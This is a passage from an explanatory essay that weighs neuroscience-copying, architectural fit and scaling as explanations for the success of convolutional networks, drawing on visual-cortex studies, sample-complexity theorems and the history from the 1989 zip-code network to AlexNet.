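Olshausen also co-wrote a 2005 review, with Carandini, Demb and five others, that gave a more favourable account. The review, *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, proposed that we know what the visual system does once we can predict its response to any stimulus, including natural scenes. Most of the models it tested begin with one or more filters like those in a convolutional network, followed by a simple non-linear function.

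Such models did best near the eye. For one cell in a guinea pig's retina, a single filter and a non-linear function predicted 81 per cent of the variation in its response to a flickering spot, though the model would soon fail if the contrast changed. One test in the thalamus used film from a camera on the head of a cat roaming through a forest, along with clips from Disney's *Tarzan*. A single filter predicted when cells would respond but not how strongly. Predictions improved when the model also adjusted its sensitivity to brightness and contrast.

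The models also captured a good deal about V1. A simple cell's receptive field predicts the stripe angle and width that the cell prefers. In ferrets viewing 500 photographs, the correlation between predicted and actual responses reached 0.73 for the best-predicted simple cell. For complex cells in cats, a model that combines two filters predicted the preferred angle to within 3.6 degrees on average.

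Predictions for moving natural scenes were much less accurate. A neuron's response varies even when the stimulus is the same, and no model can predict that noise. Researchers therefore often measure a model against the explainable variance, which is what remains after they subtract the noise. Standard models predicted about 40 per cent of the explainable variance in V1 responses to films that imitate what a neuron receives as the eyes explore a scene. For V4, further along the ventral stream, the figure was about 10 per cent, and Carandini and colleagues wrote that in V4 and similar areas "most of the knowable is still unknown." The V4 figure came from preliminary work with a model that ignored timing.

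David Tolhurst and Olshausen, who both contributed to the review, disagreed about what the V1 results meant. Tolhurst, who wrote the part on simple cells, thought the model was basically sound and its known failures called for additions. Olshausen thought the failures were more fundamental, because the models missed some responses altogether. He suspected that nobody could predict one neuron's responses well without knowing what its neighbours were doing. The evidence could not settle the disagreement, since nobody had yet built a V1 model with many of the known non-linear effects and tested it on complex films.

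Even Tolhurst's more optimistic view gives little support to the copying explanation, because much of this knowledge came after the neocognitron. Experimenters had found in 1978 that simple cells add up light as a filter does in important respects, but the two-filter model of complex cells dates from 1985 and the normalisation model from 1992. The division into simple and complex cells has itself become doubtful. Some researchers now see a continuum, and *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* notes that many V1 neurons fit neither type.

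### Networks that came before the understanding

Knowledge of V4 has grown since 2005, but largely with the help of convolutional networks. Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, looked for models of macaque V4 neurons that were accurate and small enough for people to understand. They described the method in detail in an earlier version, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (2023). They recorded from three monkeys in 44 sessions, each with about 50 neurons and 2,000 images, and set aside four sessions for testing.

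Their first model fed each image into ResNet50, a convolutional network already trained to recognise objects. Smaller convolutional networks then used the activity of one of its middle layers to predict V4 responses. In the 2023 version, this model predicted a median of 60 per cent of the explainable variance on new images, compared with 45 per cent for ResNet50 with a simpler, linear connection to the neurons. But it had 60 million adjustable numbers, so nobody could follow how it worked.

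Cowley and colleagues then used the large model to train small ones. They ran 12 million photographs through it, trained a five-layer network to reproduce its predictions, and removed filters that contributed little. The resulting model for a typical neuron had 164 filters and about 5,000 times fewer adjustable numbers than the large model, yet predicted 55 per cent of the explainable variance. When they trained the small network directly on the recordings, it predicted only 11 per cent, because it overfitted the limited data.

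In a harder test, the team used each compact model to generate an image that should strongly excite the neuron it modeled, then showed the images to the monkeys. The neurons responded about 2.5 times as strongly to these images as to ordinary photographs.

The compact models were small enough for Cowley and colleagues to study how they worked. The models had similar filters in their early layers and differed mainly in how later layers combined the results. By taking apart a model that detected dots, the researchers formed a hypothesis about the circuit that dot-selective V4 neurons use. They could also greatly compress models of V1 and IT.

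The engineering came before the understanding. The team started with a network that already recognised objects and used it to build an accurate but opaque model of V4. In 2026, 46 years after the neocognitron, they made a proposal about one kind of neuron. Physiologists still have to test whether V4 is wired that way. The compact models can't show that V4 is a convolutional network, because the team built them with convolutional layers. In WBHM's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons*, Cowley called researchers "very impoverished" in their understanding of how such AI systems work, and said the same of the brain.

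### The fast first sweep

There is better evidence that the circuit is feed-forward, at least for quick recognition. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, showed people photographs they had never seen before, each for 20 milliseconds, and asked them to respond only if there was an animal. They were right 94 per cent of the time, with a median response time of 445 milliseconds. That includes the time taken to move, so the researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Activity on trials with and without an animal diverged about 150 milliseconds after the photograph appeared.

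By then the signal has probably passed through the retina, the thalamus, V1, V2, V4 and IT. If these six stages take equally long, each lasts 25 milliseconds, enough for a neuron firing 100 times a second to produce two or three spikes. That leaves little time for signals to travel around long loops. Practice doesn't shorten the process. *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization* (Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues, 2001) found that people who had trained on a set of photographs for three weeks categorised new scenes just as fast as the familiar ones.

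Recordings from inside the brain fit this account. In 2005 Hung and colleagues found that the first responses in IT already carry enough information to identify an object, as *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* recounts. James DiCarlo and colleagues have used the term core object recognition for the ability to recognise an object quickly despite changes in its position, size, pose or lighting. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* notes that people and macaques can do this from views shorter than 100 milliseconds, and that in normal viewing the eyes jump to a new place every 200 to 250 milliseconds, so a single glance gives them enough time.

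Experimenters can also try to cut the later processing short by showing a meaningless pattern, called a mask, about 50 to 100 milliseconds after the image appears. The mask seems to interrupt looping signals. Kreiman and Serre write in *Beyond the feedforward sweep* that it leaves the first wave of selective activity along the ventral stream intact, and that people can still recognise many objects.

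These results are good evidence that easy recognition relies mostly on a single forward sweep of signals, but they don't rule out a role for feedback. Signals from one area can affect the area below it in as little as 10 milliseconds, so short feedback loops fit easily into 150 milliseconds. The experiments also came too late to guide the inventors of the 1989 networks, since the first was done seven years later.

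Engineering has also provided some evidence for neuroscience. Serre (2019), in *Deep Learning*, argues that the success of convolutional networks supports the long-held hypothesis that the brain can categorise images in a single sweep. If neuroscientists still needed that support after 2012, they had not established the hypothesis before engineers built the networks.

### Loops in the ventral stream

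The visual cortex has feedback connections as well as feed-forward ones. Kreiman and Serre describe more than 30 areas arranged in a clear hierarchy, with connections running both up and down. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* reports that every feed-forward connection within the ventral stream has at least one counterpart that runs backwards or sideways, and concludes that the stream is better understood as highly recurrent, or full of loops.

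Such connections are numerous even where signals first reach the cortex. Olshausen cites anatomical work showing that less than 5 per cent of the excitatory input to layer 4 of V1, the layer that receives signals from the thalamus, comes from the thalamus. Most of the rest comes from other cortical cells. The thalamus has more influence than its share of the connections suggests, but another study he cites still attributes at most 35 per cent of a V1 neuron's response to it.

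Timing experiments suggest that the loops contribute to recognition when the task is hard. For *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes*, researchers showed people images in very rapid succession and recorded the magnetic fields their brains produced. When each image was shown more briefly, the first wave of activity peaked earlier, because the next image cut it off, but information about the object's category peaked later. A purely feed-forward system should not need extra time to make up for a weaker signal. The researchers concluded that looping signals provided additional processing, and traced their effect to early visual cortex.

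Masking provides similar evidence. A mask that leaves simple recognition largely intact interferes with recognizing incomplete patterns, which takes longer. *Beyond core object recognition* also attributes the recognition of partly hidden objects to recurrent processing. Even the animal task becomes more sensitive to masking when the animal is further away in the picture. Masking is an indirect method, and Kreiman and Serre acknowledge a dispute over whether it isolates the first sweep, but the timing results support the same conclusion without relying on a mask.

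The feed-forward account is therefore a fair approximation for the first 150 milliseconds or so of processing an easy image, but it describes the circuit poorly. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* likewise treats it as a first-order framework, and points out that IT responses keep changing even when the image does not.

The success of feed-forward networks can't show that the loops are unimportant, because a feed-forward network can do the work of a loop. Suppose that a layer of neurons repeatedly updates its activity $h$ using the same connections $W$ and the same input $x$:

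$$h_{t+1}=f(Wh_t+Ux)$$

An engineer can write out each update as a separate layer, giving every layer the same weights and its own copy of the input. The result has no loops and computes exactly the same thing. Kreiman and Serre suggest that brains use loops because they need fewer cells and less wiring, and can spend more time on harder images without growing new layers. A very deep convolutional network may therefore be doing with extra layers some of what the cortex does with extra time. (Engineers have also built networks with loops, a more literal way to copy the cortex.)

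### What an engineer needed in 1980

Whether the visual cortex was "understood" depends on what understanding means. To copy a circuit exactly, an engineer has to know which cells connect to which and what each connection does. It takes less to know a principle the circuit follows, such as the repeated pairing of local detection and pooling. Predicting the circuit's responses requires only a model that gives the right firing rates for new images.

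Researchers can have one of these kinds of understanding without the others. The retina has an estimated 60 to 80 types of cell, yet the model that predicted 81 per cent of the variation in one cell's responses left out nearly all of that circuitry. The V4 model, with 60 million adjustable numbers, predicted responses before anyone could explain how. Researchers kept roughly the same arithmetic for normalisation but changed their minds about the mechanism. They first thought that neurons inhibit one another, and some later proposed that the connections from the thalamus weaken with use.

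Fukushima needed only the principle. Serre similarly describes the central insight behind early models of the ventral stream, including the neocognitron, as the idea that a series of convolution and pooling steps can approximate how neurons along the stream become more selective and more tolerant. Fukushima's program had to recognise digits, so he did not need to predict firing rates. He also did not need an accurate wiring diagram, and he built on Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy knowing that part of it was wrong. The principle did not even have to be true of the brain, because he could test it by building the network and showing it digits.

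The small part of V1 that neuroscientists understood may have been the part that mattered, as a defender of the copying explanation could argue, but this was hard to see at the time. As late as 2005, Olshausen wrote that years of effort in computer vision had failed to extract even the outline of an object using filters modelled on simple or complex cells. This part of the biology looked like the right part to borrow only after engineers had trained many layers of filters on large sets of images.

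The first premise is therefore false if "understood" means that neuroscientists knew the circuit or could predict its responses. It is defensible only if it means that they had proposed a useful principle and had some evidence for it. But this weaker premise doesn't support the claim that engineers must wait for neuroscience to explain the circuits behind other abilities. Engineers working on language or planning could also start from a partly confirmed idea, from neuroscience or elsewhere, and test it by building something.

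## What can be proved about local connections and shared weights

Besides building networks, researchers can test an idea about vision by defining a task exactly and proving how many examples each design needs to learn it. Such a proof doesn't depend on where the design came from, so it can test the structure explanation without referring to the brain. The proofs so far show that local connections and shared weights can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. The results conflict on which of the two matters more, and all of them concern tasks much simpler than recognising objects in photographs.

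### What weight sharing guarantees

Weight sharing gives a convolutional layer the translation equivariance described earlier. In general, an operation $f$ is equivariant to a change $g$ of the image $x$ if

$$f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$$

and invariant if $f(g\cdot x)=f(x)$, so that the output does not change at all. A feature map should be equivariant, because later layers need to know where the features are. The final answer, "cat", should be invariant.

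Even a single convolutional layer is equivariant only to shifts by whole pixels, as McGreivy and Hakim (2022) show in *Convolutional layers are equivariant to discrete shifts but not continuous translations*. The design of a convolutional network therefore does not guarantee that it can recognise an object anywhere in the image, although people often assume it does. In their example, a scene that is dark on the left and bright on the right produces four pixels with the values 0, 0, 1, 1. A layer takes the difference between neighbouring pixels, doubles it, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with zero. Its output is 1 at the edge and 0 elsewhere. If the scene moves half a pixel to the right, the pixels become 0, 0, 0.5, 1. The largest difference is now only 0.5, so the output is 0 everywhere and the layer fails to detect the edge.

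Stacking equivariant layers also doesn't make a network invariant. A network could become invariant by averaging each feature map over all positions, since the average is the same wherever the activity lies. But a classic convolutional network ends in fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each position in the maps. If all the shoes in the training set are on the left, the network has no examples of shoes on the right from which to learn the weights that link that side of the maps to "shoe".

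Biscione and Bowers (2021) tested this in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*. They trained seven convolutional networks on images 50 pixels across that always appeared at the left edge of a canvas 224 pixels across, then tested them with the same images moved around the canvas. Every network scored at least 95 per cent at the trained position. When AlexNet started from random weights, its accuracy over the whole canvas was no better than guessing. Only DenseNet-121 did well on most of the image sets without earlier training.

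Networks pretrained on ImageNet did better at new positions in every case. Biscione and Bowers suspected that random cropping was responsible, because it shows a network the same object in many places. In a second experiment, training on simple images scattered over the canvas often, but not always, had a similar effect. The invariance could also weaken. After networks had learned to recognise three-dimensional objects everywhere, further training with the objects in only one place reduced their accuracy over the whole canvas from at least 95 per cent to about 80. Much of the invariance credited to the design of convolutional networks therefore comes from their training data.

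### Counting examples

A fully connected layer has far more weights than a convolutional one, but that alone doesn't prove it needs far more training examples. A wide enough fully connected network can compute anything a convolutional network can if some of its weights are zero and others are equal. A proof that it needs more examples has to show that training will not find those settings without a lot of data. Such a proof compares sample complexity, the smallest number of training examples with which a given network and training method reach a chosen error rate on new data.

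Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) found a way to do this in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* Their proof relies on rotations of the space of possible images. An image with $d$ pixels is a point in $d$-dimensional space, and rotating that space replaces each pixel with a mixture of many pixels. A photograph rotated this way would look like noise to a person, not like a picture turned on its side.

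A fully connected network learns from rotated images exactly as well as from the originals. Its first layer multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$. If a rotation $U$ turns the input into $Ux$, the weights $WU^{\top}$ give the same result as before:

$$(WU^{\top})(Ux)=Wx$$

If the starting weights are drawn at random from a bell curve, $WU^{\top}$ is as likely a starting point as $W$, and every step of ordinary gradient descent preserves the match between the two. So the training method is equivariant to rotations.

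This is a handicap, because a network that can learn one task must then be able to learn every rotated version of it from the same number of examples. Li and colleagues chose a task with $2d$ random inputs, in which the network must determine whether the squares of the first half add up to more than the squares of the second half. This task has at least $(C/\varepsilon)^{d(d-1)/2}$ clearly different rotated versions, where $C$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ sets how different they must be. Each yes-or-no label provides at most one bit, so the number of examples needed to pick out the right version grows as the logarithm of this quantity, or as $d^2$. For a two-layer convolutional network, the number of examples needed does not grow with $d$. Its training is not equivariant to rotations, because a rotation would destroy the local patches on which its filters work.

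In a related task the network has to predict a weighted sum of squared pixels, with $d$ unknown weights. To bring the squared error down to 10 per cent of the average squared answer, a fully connected network needs at least

$$0.9\times\frac{d(d+3)}{2}-1$$

examples, while $d$ examples are enough for a convolutional network. For a 32 by 32 image, that is at least 473,241 against at most 1,024.

These results don't cover Adam, a popular training method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. With Adam, shuffling the pixels by a fixed rule, as in the earlier example of scrambled photographs, is the only such change that makes no difference to how well a fully connected network learns. For such methods, Li and colleagues proved a smaller gap between fully connected and convolutional networks. In their task, a network must tell whether the two white pixels in a row of $d$ pixels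 are next to each other or have one pixel between them. A fully connected network needs at least $d/10$ examples to get its error rate down to 25 per cent, or 103 examples if the row has 1,024 pixels. With nine examples, a convolutional network has a 99 per cent chance of making no errors.

Li and colleagues also tested networks on classifying colour images by whether red or green was stronger. Convolutional networks did better on both random noise and real photographs, so the gap is not confined to artificial inputs. The task was still artificial, because the answer had nothing to do with what the photographs showed.

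### Separating locality from sharing

In *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) looked for a task closer to vision, where the answer depends on a local pattern that can appear anywhere, like a cat in a photograph. Each image has $k$ patches of $p$ pixels, with noise throughout. One patch, chosen at random, also contains an unknown pattern, either as it is or with light and dark reversed. The network has to classify the image by which version it contains.

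| Network | Examples needed | 64 patches of 16 pixels | 4 patches of 256 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | at least $k^2p$ | 65,536 | 4,096 |
| Locally connected | between $kp$ and $k(k+p)$ | 1,024 to 5,120 | 1,024 to 1,040 |
| Convolutional | at most $k+p$ | 80 | 260 |

Both columns of numbers are for a 32 by 32 image. The formulas leave out constants, the noise level and some logarithmic factors, so the numbers are useful for comparing designs but are not real counts of examples.

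A fully connected network must learn the pattern separately for each of the $k$ places, and only one example in $k$ helps with each place. For each place it must also search all $kp$ pixels, which gives $k\times kp$. A locally connected network also learns each place separately, but it searches only the $p$ pixels of one patch. A convolutional network combines the examples from all places. The extra $k$ in its formula comes from the way Lahoti and colleagues analysed gradient descent, and may reflect a real limitation of gradient descent.

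With 64 small patches, the bounds guarantee that locality and sharing each cut the number of examples by a factor of 12.8, ignoring the omitted factors. With four large patches, each cuts it by only about 3.9, because the pattern has fewer places to appear. Locality and sharing therefore reduce the number of examples equally, although sharing saved 25 times as much as locality in the earlier count of weights, so the number of weights a design saves is a poor guide to the number of examples it saves.

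The noise in this task is independent from patch to patch, but nearby parts of a real photograph tend to look alike. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) examines the effect of this difference. In its model, a network learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed convolutional network, using each training example only once. If the N positions in the image are independent, a locally connected network follows exactly the same learning curve as a convolutional one but takes N times as long, which matches the earlier count of training patches for the zip-code digits.

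Correlated positions reduce this advantage and can reverse it. With noisy labels and the same small learning rate, the convolutional network ends up with the larger error. By Mori and Weber's formulas, it is about 3.2 times as large as the locally connected network's for six positions with a correlation of 0.5. A shared filter makes the same mistake everywhere, and when the positions are correlated these mistakes add up instead of cancelling. When each network had its own best learning rate, the locally connected one did better after short training and the convolutional one after long training. Sharing therefore did not give the advantage on scarce data that one might expect. In the model, every pair of positions has the same correlation, whereas in photographs the correlation fades with distance, so it is hard to say how large the effect is in practice.

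### Why depth helps

The structure explanation also credits the stack of layers, on the grounds that objects have parts made of smaller parts. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016) turned this into mathematics in *Why and When Can Deep*, a review of their theorems on compositional functions, which are functions built out of other functions. An example with eight inputs combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs until one number is left:

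$$u_i=a_i(x_{2i-1},x_{2i})\;\text{ for } i=1,\dots,4,\qquad v_1=b_1(u_1,u_2),\quad v_2=b_2(u_3,u_4),\qquad f=c(v_1,v_2)$$

Each of the seven functions $a_i$, $b_1$, $b_2$ and $c$ has only two inputs. A network with a single hidden layer cannot use this arrangement and has to treat $f$ like any other function of eight variables. To guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ for every function of $n$ variables with $r$ continuous derivatives, it needs about $\varepsilon^{-n/r}$ units. A deep network with the same tree of connections as the function needs about $(n-1)\,\varepsilon^{-2/r}$. With eight inputs, one derivative and an error of 0.1, the shallow network needs about 100 million units and the deep one about 700, again leaving out constants. Mathematicians call this exponential growth in units with the number of inputs the curse of dimensionality.

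The proof does not require all the functions at one level to be the same, as they would be with weight sharing, so Poggio and colleagues concluded that the exponential advantage comes from locality. To check this, they trained five-layer networks with and without weight sharing on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Both clearly beat fully connected networks. But the training set included shifted copies of the photographs, which may have given the network without sharing some of the benefit of sharing.

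These theorems concern how large a network must be to represent a function, not whether it can learn the function from examples. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Position*, which Poggio co-wrote, that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is made up of a manageable number of functions with few inputs each. They also point out that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, no efficient method can learn all such functions from examples. Their proof makes the argument from depth very general, but it also means that compositional structure is not special to images. Convolutional networks must therefore suit images for a more specific reason, such as that combining neighbouring pixels is a good first step.

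Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) studied learning directly in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. Their random hierarchy model generates artificial data from the top down. Each class can appear as any of $m$ combinations of high-level features, each of those features as any of $m$ combinations of simpler ones, and so on through $L$ levels. In their experiments, deep networks learned to treat interchangeable combinations alike, and needed about

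$$P^{*}\approx n_c\,m^{L}$$

examples, where $n_c$ is the number of classes. Networks with one hidden layer needed a fixed share of all possible inputs. With six classes, six versions of each feature, three levels and two parts per feature, the formula gives 1,296 examples, while the number of possible inputs is 1,679,616. For CIFAR-10, plausible values of $m$ and $L$ give between about 1,000 and 30,000 examples, which is roughly what modern networks need, though the range depends heavily on the values chosen.

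Deep fully connected networks also succeeded on this task, so the result supports depth rather than convolution. The deep networks also needed correlations between small groups of features and the class. When the researchers removed these correlations, even convolutional networks that matched the hierarchy did little better than guessing after seeing more than 90 per cent of the possible data.

A later paper, *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025), does show an advantage for convolution. It used similar data but a different task, predicting the last symbol of a sequence, and compared convolutional networks with transformers, which learn which positions should exchange information. In one setting, the theory predicts that the avoidable part of the loss falls as $1/N$ for a convolutional network and as $1/\sqrt{N}$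 for a transformer, where $N$ is the number of examples. Cutting that part to a tenth takes ten times as many examples with a convolutional network and a hundred times as many with a transformer. The measured curves agreed well with the theory. Locally connected networks at first improved as fast as convolutional ones, then slowed to the transformers' rate, so the lasting advantage came from weight sharing.

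The apparent conflict with Poggio and colleagues, who credited locality, arises because they studied the size of the network rather than the number of examples. The result also depends on the task. In the 2025 model, the same rules apply at every position, as weight sharing assumes, and the filters fitted the hierarchy perfectly. Mori and Weber cite an earlier analysis of a different kind of learner in which locality, not sharing, determined how fast the error fell.

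### What to expect as data grow

An advantage in sample complexity matters most when examples are scarce. If one design needs 80 examples and another needs 65,536, they will perform very differently after 1,000 examples and about equally well after a million. The theorems therefore support the structure explanation where data are limited, but they also lead us to expect the gap to close as data grow, as the scaling explanation predicts. Experiments with vision transformers broadly fit this pattern. But the gap can close slowly. If the convolutional network's loss falls as $1/N$ and the transformer's as $1/\sqrt{N}$, both approach the same limit, but the transformer needs roughly the square of the number of examples to get equally close. The better-fitting design would therefore still be a good choice for anyone who wants very low error.

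It is uncertain how far these results apply to real networks. The lower bounds for fully connected networks apply to training that starts from suitably random weights and treats all rotations, or at least all shufflings, of the input alike. They do not apply to a vision transformer, which starts with the image already divided into patches. Some of the figures for convolutional networks assume that training finds the filters that best fit the examples, which gradient descent does not guarantee. Lahoti and colleagues, and Mori and Weber, also analysed networks with one hidden layer whose outputs are added up over all positions, which builds in an invariance that AlexNet lacked. According to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), the theory of why convolutional networks beat fully connected ones is incomplete.

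These proofs do not depend on Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from cats. The design's fit with images can therefore explain, without reference to biology, why a convolutional network needs far fewer examples. This does not refute the copying explanation, since the cortex may have local connections for the same mathematical reason.

The training data can supply that fit instead of the network. *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning* (2026) proved that exploiting a symmetry of the task, such as an answer that stays the same when the input is shifted, reduces the number of examples needed by a factor that grows with the size of the input. It compared two ways of exploiting the symmetry, sharing weights and adding transformed copies of the training examples. *Data Augmentation* (2026) proved, for classical statistical methods rather than neural networks, that a small random selection of transformations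 is enough on average for the full statistical benefit, although exact invariance can require all of them. An engineer who trains a general-purpose network on shifted photographs therefore uses the same fact about images that Fukushima built into his cell-planes.

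## The same design with more data and computing power

The proofs concern artificial tasks. For real images, the closest thing to an experiment on scale is the period from 1980 to 2012, when engineers kept the neocognitron's basic design while training sets and computing power grew by orders of magnitude. If the design copied from the brain accounted for most of the networks' success, the extra data and computing power should have brought only modest gains. The comparison is fairest from 1989 onwards, because the neocognitron learned by a different rule from the later networks.

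### From 7,291 digits to 1.2 million photographs

The table compares the 1989 zip-code network with two successors, LeNet-5 and AlexNet. In 1998, LeCun and colleagues described LeNet-5, which banks used to read cheques. The AlexNet figures come from *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of their 2012 paper with a new prologue and epilogue.

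| | Zip-code network, 1989 | LeNet-5, 1998 | AlexNet, 2012 | Growth, 1989 to 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 4 | 7, including 2 for pooling | 8, plus pooling | 2 times |
| Weights | 9,760 | 60,000 | 60 million | 6,100 times |
| Training images | 7,291 | 60,000 | 1.2 million | 165 times |
| Numbers in each image | 256 | 1,024 | 150,528 | 588 times |
| Multiplications per image | 64,000 | about 400,000 | about 720 million | 11,000 times |
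| Passes through the training set | 23 | 20 | about 90 | 4 times |
| Hardware | Sun-4/260 workstation | One 200 MHz processor | Two GTX 580 graphics processors | |
| Training time | 3 days | 2 to 3 days | 5 to 6 days | 2 times |
| Error on new images | 5.0% | 0.95% | 18.2% | Not comparable |

The error rates measure different things. The first two are the shares of digits misread on two different test sets. The third is the share of photographs for which AlexNet's five best guesses were all wrong.

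Multiplying three of the rows gives the arithmetic in each training run, counting only the forward direction. For the 1989 network it is

$$64{,}000\times 7{,}291\times 23\approx 1.1\times 10^{10}$$

multiplications. The same sum gives about $4.8\times10^{11}$ for LeNet-5 and $7.8\times10^{16}$ for AlexNet. The amount grew about 45 times between 1989 and 1998, then about 160,000 times by 2012. Training times hardly changed, because engineers tended to build the largest network they could train in a few days. On LeNet-5's processor, AlexNet would have taken roughly a thousand years. Even LeNet-5 had been out of reach in 1989, when by its designers' estimate it would have needed several weeks of training and more data than they had.

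More data and computing power also helped when the rest of the design stayed the same. LeNet-5's error rate fell as its training set grew from 15,000 digits to 60,000, and fell again, from 0.95 to 0.8 per cent, when the team added distorted copies of the digits. A version of AlexNet with half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers had an error rate 1.2 percentage points higher. Krizhevsky and colleagues predicted in 2012 that faster chips and bigger datasets would be enough to improve their results. By 2015, according to Serre, a convolutional network with 152 layers had an error rate of 3.5 per cent, though new ways of training very deep networks contributed.

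Copying the brain's design cannot by itself explain gains this large. Defenders of the copying explanation could point out that a visual cortex also needs a great deal of visual experience, but that makes the training as important as the circuit.

### What else changed

AlexNet was larger than LeNet-5 and also used a different kind of unit. It replaced LeNet-5's S-shaped units with rectified units, which set negative values to zero, as in the earlier neocognitron. In a test on small photographs, a network with rectified units reached a training error of 25 per cent six times faster than one with S-shaped units. Krizhevsky and colleagues adopted rectified units for their speed.

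The idea most clearly taken from neuroscience was response normalisation, which reduces a unit's output when units in neighbouring feature maps are active at the same position. Krizhevsky and colleagues described it as a form of lateral inhibition inspired by real neurons, and found that it lowered the error by 1.2 percentage points. Max-pooling also has a precedent in neuroscience, in a 1999 model of the visual cortex that Serre cites.

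Two other changes reduced overfitting. Dropout switches off each unit in a layer with probability one half during training, so that no unit depends on particular others. The justification was statistical, because dropout approximates the average of many different networks with little computation. Data augmentation, which drew on knowledge about images rather than neurons, added random crops and mirror images of each photograph. This multiplied the training set by 2,048, although the copies overlapped heavily. Without it, Krizhevsky and colleagues would have had to use a much smaller network. They also varied the colours at random, because an object remains the same object under different light.

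So neuroscience contributed to these improvements, but only slightly where anyone measured it. Normalisation gained 1.2 points, while AlexNet beat the best earlier result on the 2010 version of the contest by 8.7 points. The training method drew even less on neuroscience. Serre notes that models of the visual cortex usually learned their filters without labels, and that many researchers have long thought backpropagation biologically implausible. Yet networks trained with backpropagation learned the general-purpose visual features that the researchers modelling the cortex had hoped to obtain.

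### The margin in 2012

AlexNet's winning error of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, came from averaging the predictions of seven networks. Two of them had first trained on a larger collection of 15 million images. Those extra images explain little of the margin, since averaging five networks trained without them gave an error of 16.4 per cent, and a single such network gave 18.2 per cent. The runner-up averaged the predictions of several classifiers trained on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of hand-designed features such as SIFT.

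The advantage held on other versions of the data. On the 2010 contest's test images, AlexNet had an error of 17.0 per cent, compared with 25.7 for the best published result with hand-designed features. On a collection with 10,184 categories and 8.9 million images, a slightly deeper version had an error of 40.9 per cent, compared with 60.9 for the best published result.

The rival methods also had ImageNet, so the dataset alone can't explain AlexNet's victory. AlexNet learned its features from the photographs, using far more computation than was available in 1998. The result fits Sutton's claim that general learning overtakes handcrafted knowledge. But the contest didn't show how much of the benefit came from learning features and how much came from learning them with convolution.

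AlexNet did the most to popularise scaling, but its makers credited both scale and the network's structure. In the 2017 prologue to their paper, they wrote that learning beats programming on complicated tasks, given enough computation and data. They also wrote that neuroscientists and psychologists had proposed a hierarchy of feature detectors without knowing how a system could learn one. In the original paper, they argued that even ImageNet was too small to specify the problem of recognising objects, so a network needed prior knowledge to make up for missing data. Convolutional networks supplied that knowledge through "strong and mostly correct assumptions about the nature of images".

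### Running the 1989 network again

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the zip-code network and then improved it one step at a time, separating some of the influences that AlexNet combined. His blog post *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now* describes the work, and Chameleon Cloud's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) adapts it into exercises for students.

Karpathy acknowledged that his reproduction was rough. The original digits seem to be lost, so he shrank digits from MNIST, the collection used for LeNet-5, to 16 by 16 pixels and used as many training and test images as the 1989 team. He also had to guess how the team set the starting weights and connected the first two layers. Training took about 90 seconds on a laptop, some 3,000 times faster than in 1989. The network misread 4.09 per cent of the test digits, compared with 5.0 per cent in the original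 paper, but made more mistakes than the original on its training digits.

| Version | Training digits | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 1989 | 7,291 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's reproduction | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| With a modern loss for choosing among categories | 7,291 | 4.38% |
| Also with a version of Adam | 7,291 | 3.59% |
| Also with shifts of up to one pixel | 7,291 | 2.19% |
| Also with dropout and rectified units | 7,291 | 1.59% |
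| Reproduction without these changes, more data | 50,000 | 2.74% |
| All changes, more data | 50,000 | 1.25% |

The test set has only 2,007 digits, so the smaller differences may be chance, but the large ones are informative. Newer training methods cut the error by about 60 per cent without adding weights or training digits, although training took almost four times as long. Nearly seven times as much data cut the error by about a third with the old methods. With the new methods, the extra data reduced it only from 1.59 to 1.25 per cent. Karpathy expected further progress to require a larger network, and therefore a bigger computer.

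The reproduction used a computer 3,000 times as fast, but the 1989 network's error stayed roughly the same. Faster chips help when engineers use them to train larger networks, train on more images or train for longer.

Shifting the digits by a pixel produced the biggest single improvement, and Karpathy checked that longer training alone did not explain it. Shifted examples still helped a convolutional network because, as Biscione and Bowers found, the design does not make it invariant to position. None of the improvements depended on a new discovery about the brain. Rectified units have a biological precedent, but they made little difference on their own in a network this small.

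### The missing comparison

Scaling explains the timing of the success well. Yuille and Liu (2018) write in *Deep Nets* that researchers had developed almost all the basic ideas by the 1990s, but that the strengths of those ideas became apparent only with big datasets and powerful computers. However, all three networks in the first table were convolutional, so the record can't show whether a different design would have done as well with the same data and computing power.

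The 1998 paper includes a partial control, because LeCun and colleagues trained several kinds of program on the same 60,000 digits. A fully connected network with one hidden layer and about 240,000 weights misread 4.7 per cent of new digits. The best fully connected network with two hidden layers, which was also trained on distorted examples, misread 2.45 per cent. A small convolutional network with about 2,600 weights misread 1.7 per cent. This supports the structure explanation, because the small network had neither more data nor more weights.

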